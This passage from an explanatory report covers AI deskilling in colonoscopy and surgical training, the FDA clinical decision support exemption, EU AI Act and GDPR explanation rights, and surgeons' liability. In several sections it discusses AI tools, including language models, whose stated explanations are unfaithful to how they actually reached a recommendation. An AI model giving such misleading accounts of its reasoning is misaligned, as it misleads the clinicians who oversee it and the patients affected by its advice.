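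Even if the AI caused the fall in the detection rate, that doesn't show that the endoscopists lost any skill. They may have become used to software that marks polyps and searched less carefully when it was off. A reminder might correct that quickly, whereas a lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

### A different result in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study. The main measure was how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

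| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced group while it was on. After it was turned off, neither group performed significantly better or worse than at the start. The apparent gain from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared when the analysis adjusted for differences between endoscopists, because three of the seven did very few procedures in the last phase.

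This is evidence against a large and lasting loss of skill, but it doesn't refute the Polish finding. For the experienced group, the data were compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. Also, the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using the AI, while the Polish centres had started using it routinely and performed only some procedures without it. Switching back and forth may encourage more reliance than giving the tool up. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, draws a similarly reassuring conclusion from another study by Okumura and colleagues.

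The Norwegian trial also provides little evidence on whether AI keeps trainees from acquiring skills in the first place. Even its "inexperienced" endoscopists had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies, so they had learned the basics without AI.

### Surgeons who train with AI

Deskilling has been predicted for surgeons but not yet shown. *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of it in only one study across all of medicine, the Polish one. Only one of the 13 Norwegian endoscopists was a surgeon. Finding a polyp is a narrower task than deciding where to cut, so the colonoscopy results may not apply to operating.

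There is even less evidence for the prediction that residents will fail to acquire skills. The McGill trials come closest to testing it, because the students finished by performing an operation unaided. Those who had used the Virtual Operative Assistant scored better on the ICEMS than those who had received no feedback, so this kind of tutor can build a skill that lasts at least a few minutes after the feedback ends. But the students were beginners in a single session, and nobody tested them months later or on a patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, another review, adds that simulators don't fully reproduce the emotional pressure, teamwork and varied tissue of a real operation.

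Surgeons who train with such tools will be able to judge the tools' advice only if they also learn a standard of good technique from somewhere else. If Ms Dean's whole idea of good technique came from four measures, she would have no reason to object that the tutor ignores the speed of tumour removal, an omission that a neurosurgeon who had learned from colleagues and patients would notice at once. In the 2022 trial, 22 of the 23 students who used the tutor said they would prefer to learn from both an AI and an expert, which would give them that second standard.

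No study described here has shown that explanations protect skill. In the 2022 trial, the students who saw the tutor's reasons also saw its rating and videos, and no group received the rating alone. In the 2025 trial, all three groups received advice on specific errors. The colonoscopy studies compared work before and after the introduction of AI, not AI with and without explanations.

Explanations could help or hinder learning. An explanation might teach a resident what to look for, so that they can manage without the AI later, but it might also spare them the effort of working out the answer. Pugh and colleagues note that some difficulty makes learning last, and they want AI teaching to preserve that difficulty. A fair test would give two groups of residents the same AI advice, some of it wrong, but explain the advice to only one group. Months later, both groups would operate without the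 AI.

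## What the law requires a surgeon or patient to be told

Developers have mostly decided for themselves what explanations their tools provide. In the United States, some software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can review the basis for its advice. The European Union will require makers of AI medical devices to ensure that hospitals can interpret the output. It also gives patients a right to an explanation in a few situations.

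### The American exemption

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. Makers can sell exempt software without the FDA's clearance. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software's intended purpose must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a patient monitor.
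2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them when making a decision about a patient.

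The guidance is the FDA's interpretation of the law and is not binding. Critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it added conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA replaced it on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new version with a minor correction on January 29. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the changes as incremental.

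Software that analyses images or signals fails the first condition, however well its recommendations are explained. A single blood pressure reading counts as medical information, but continuous readings are a pattern, and so are hourly oxygen readings taken from a patient's record. Most tools that advise during an operation are therefore devices, including those that analyse live video or a pressure wave. Software that turns scans into 3D models for planning orthopaedic surgery is also a device. The exemption matters mainly for advice before and after the operation, and it covers only advice to professionals. Software that makes recommendations to patients is a device too, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products.

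For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- its purpose and its intended users and patients
- the inputs it needs, why they are relevant, and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data

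This also applies to complex and proprietary software, though the FDA doesn't specifically ask for the formula. Most of the list would help a surgeon decide whether to trust the model in general, not find out why it gave Mrs Alder a 24% risk.

One FDA example that is closer to her surgeon's question describes software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The software fails the fourth condition because the maker does not adequately disclose the inputs or describe the data, and because clinicians can't see which key variables influenced the recommendation.

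Software for urgent decisions also fails the requirement that clinicians be able to review the basis of its advice, because they are unlikely to have time. The FDA cites automation bias, which it says increases when people must act quickly. Aubreville's experiment with pathology experts only partly supports that claim.

### Three invented products

The table shows how the conditions apply to a calculator that adds up points to estimate the risk of a leak after planned bowel surgery, a tool that grades brain tumours and shows a heatmap, and a language model that reads patients' records and recommends treatment.

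| Condition | Risk calculator | Heatmap tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met | Not met | Met if it uses only reports and single results |
| Medical information | Met if every input has accepted medical relevance | Not met | Met if its information comes from accepted sources |
| Recommendations to a professional | Probably no obstacle | Not met, because it gives a diagnosis | Met if it offers a list of options |
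| Reviewable basis | Met with good documentation | Makes no difference | Doubtful |

The FDA would probably not regulate the calculator. Strictly, software that gives one specific output fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include software that estimates the risk of death and complications after a lung transplant, a task much like estimating the risk of a leak.

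The calculator might lose its exemption from FDA oversight if it used the number of the operating theatre, which has no established relevance to healing. The FDA gives the similar example of a heart-risk calculator that becomes subject to oversight when it adds genetic data without established relevance.

A calculator for emergency surgery could also be subject to FDA regulation, even if anyone can read its rules. POTTER's users might have hours to decide about one patient and minutes for another. Mrs Carr's four questions are simple, which would help her surgeon review them quickly, but the FDA treats urgency as a reason to regulate software no matter how simple it is.

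The heatmap tool is a device because it analyses a scan, so its heatmap doesn't exempt it from regulation. If the tool worked from the radiologist's written report instead, it could meet the first condition. The guidance doesn't require devices to provide an explanation, such as a heatmap, and the Hypotension Prediction Index reached the market with a secret formula.

The language model's status depends on its inputs and outputs. If its only recommendation to Mr Brook's surgeon is to operate, it probably fails the third condition, since antibiotics are an alternative for some patients. A prioritised list of both options would be acceptable. But his appendicitis may be too urgent for the model to meet the fourth condition.

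Even for a decision that could wait, the maker of a large language model would struggle to describe its training data well enough for a surgeon to judge whether it represents patients like Mr Brook. The model could show how his findings match a guideline, which the FDA suggests as a way to make the logic clear. In conventional software, that match may have produced the recommendation, but a language model can write the same account after reaching its answer another way.

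### European rules for makers and hospitals

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places many of its requirements on "high-risk" systems. Annex I lists product laws, including the law on medical devices. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment, as most software that informs treatment does. Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, such as in hiring or policing.

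Article 13 of the EU AI Act covers what a maker must tell the "deployer", which for surgical AI is usually the hospital. It requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). The Act's preamble goes further, saying that deployers should be able to understand how the system works (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 72*).

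Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the system's output, and they must be able to disregard or override that output. The maker does not have to show that this awareness leads people to reject wrong advice. An on-screen warning about automation bias might help a maker comply, but might not have stopped the surgeons in Morais and colleagues' experiment from accepting most of the wrong incisions.

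These requirements do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by a year, to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For the uses in Annex III, they start on December 2, 2027. The omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 13 and 14.

Many products will be exempt from the requirements even after 2028. If a maker has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. A heatmap tool first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without complying. However, systems intended for public authorities, which might include tools for public hospitals, must comply by August 2, 2030.

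The requirements could also become weaker before they take effect. The European Union's omnibus lets the Commission limit Articles 13 and 14 for products whose own laws provide equivalent protection, and gives it until August 2, 2027, to specify how. The European Commission's (2025) proposed revision of the medical device rules would also change the list of product laws in Annex I. The omnibus has already moved machinery to a section of Annex I to which most of the AI Act does not directly apply. If medical devices moved there too, Articles 13 and 14 would no longer apply to them directly.

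### When patients can demand an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*.

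Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only for systems listed in Annex III, and being a medical device does not put a system on that list. Mrs Alder would therefore have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of her risk score, however much the score influenced her surgeon.

Annex III includes some healthcare software, such as systems that triage emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. A triage tool can also be a medical device, and the omnibus explicitly provides for systems that fall under both annexes. Patients could then have a right to an explanation.

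The list also covers systems that evaluate students and workers. If a hospital used a rating from software like SAIS to stop a surgeon from operating, the surgeon might have a right to an explanation, even though the surgeon's patients do not. The omnibus did not postpone Article 86 itself, but the right may have little effect before December 2027, when the rules that classify these systems as high-risk start to apply.

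Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

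The Court also held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must submit it to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. If the right covered a product like the Hypotension Prediction Index, the maker's wish to keep the formula secret would not by itself be enough to justify withholding it.

However, the right may not apply to most surgical decisions, because Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing. Mrs Alder's surgeon considers the score along with her scans and wishes, and Mrs Alder has to agree to the operation. In surgery, Article 22 would most clearly apply to software that removed patients from a waiting list without anyone reviewing its decisions.

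A decision can still fall under the rule even if a human signs off on it. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held in 2023 that a credit score can be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. If Mrs Alder's surgeon switched to a stoma whenever a score exceeded 20%, she could argue that the surgeon had drawn strongly on it. Her argument would be much weaker if the surgeon had weighed the score carefully. Courts would have to decide whether the reasoning in a credit case applies to a surgeon's clinical judgement.

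Even without a right to an explanation, patients can ask for a copy of their personal data and have errors corrected. The copy could show, for instance, that an albumin result belongs to someone else.

### Faithful or only intelligible

An explanation can be intelligible, meaning that its audience can understand it, but unfaithful to how the AI reached its recommendation. Some legal rules exclude such explanations more clearly than others.

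| Rule | Does it require a faithful explanation? | What must the maker or hospital provide? |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption | Arguably, but it sets no test | The maker describes the inputs, data, validation and relevant patient information |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Not explicitly | The maker documents compliance for the device's assessment |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No; it concerns oversight | The maker documents how people can oversee the system |
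| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably, about the AI's role | The hospital explains that role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR | Yes, where it applies | The hospital explains the procedure and principles used |

What the American wording requires depends on the meaning of "basis". If it means whatever produced the recommendation, an unfaithful explanation does not reveal it. If it means the evidence that supports the recommendation, a guideline could be the basis even if it did not influence the software. The FDA's request for the key variables that influenced a recommendation fits the first meaning, and its emphasis on guidelines and published studies fits the second.

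The FDA does not say how a maker should prove that the listed variables were influential. It notes that developers may need usability testing, but this would show whether clinicians can understand and use an explanation, not whether it is faithful. The fidelity tests that Lago and colleagues proposed would be more relevant.

Article 13 requires that a hospital be able to interpret the software's output, which it may manage without knowing how the software produced it. For example, a surgeon can interpret a score after being told that about 24 in 100 patients with that score have a leak. A hospital could still argue that the maker has breached the article because a misleading list of risk factors prevents the hospital from using the score appropriately.

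The assessment of a medical device will cover compliance with Articles 13 and 14, and an independent body will often check the maker's documentation. The technical standards that would help makers prove compliance are late, which is one reason for the postponement. A standard for faithful explanations would also have to specify how to measure faithfulness, because different measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

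The Court's ruling on the GDPR most clearly requires explanations to be faithful. People can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, according to the judgment as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A plausible list of factors that the software did not use would not meet this standard.

A faithful explanation need not reproduce the whole model. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. A hospital could test such a statement by changing one input, such as Mrs Alder's theatre number, and rerunning the software.

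### Following or overriding the advice

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a surgeon was negligent for following or rejecting advice that an AI had explained, though private settlements could conceal some disputes. Lawyers therefore have to reason from general principles. In most common-law countries, a patient must show that the surgeon's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent surgeon and that this caused the injury. An AI's recommendation does not set that standard, but its explanation can be evidence of what the surgeon knew.

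Suppose Mrs Alder's surgeon gives her a stoma because of the 24% score, and later learns that theatre 6 had raised it. If the screen had listed albumin and steroids as the reasons, the surgeon could argue that any competent colleague would have believed the score. Lopes and colleagues expect explanations to help surgeons defend themselves in court, but this defence would rest on an unfaithful explanation. Mrs Alder's lawyers could reply that the surgeon should have found out whether anyone had tested the explanations.

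If the screen had listed theatre 6, the explanation would count against the surgeon, because it gave an obvious reason to doubt the score and the surgeon ignored that reason. A careless surgeon could therefore be more exposed to a claim if the explanation is faithful than if it is unfaithful. Mrs Alder would still have to show that the mistake made a difference. She would probably lose if the surgeon would have recommended a stoma anyway because of the poor blood supply to her bowel.

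If the surgeon rejects the advice, joins the bowel, and the join leaks, the albumin and steroids listed in the AI's explanation would help Mrs Alder show that the surgeon knew of the danger. But a leak doesn't prove negligence, because even if the 24% leak estimate was accurate, about three in four such joins would have held. The surgeon could point to the reasons for making the join, including Mrs Alder's informed preference to avoid a stoma. Reasons recorded in a note before the operation would be more convincing than reasons recalled after the leak.

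The maker might also try to shift responsibility to the surgeon. Exempt American software must be intended for professionals who do not rely primarily on its recommendations, so the maker could argue that a surgeon who relied primarily on them had misused the software. The surgeon could answer that experiments on automation bias have found that competent colleagues often accept wrong advice. A court might accept this answer if it compared the surgeon with typical colleagues, but might reject it if it asked what a careful surgeon should have noticed.
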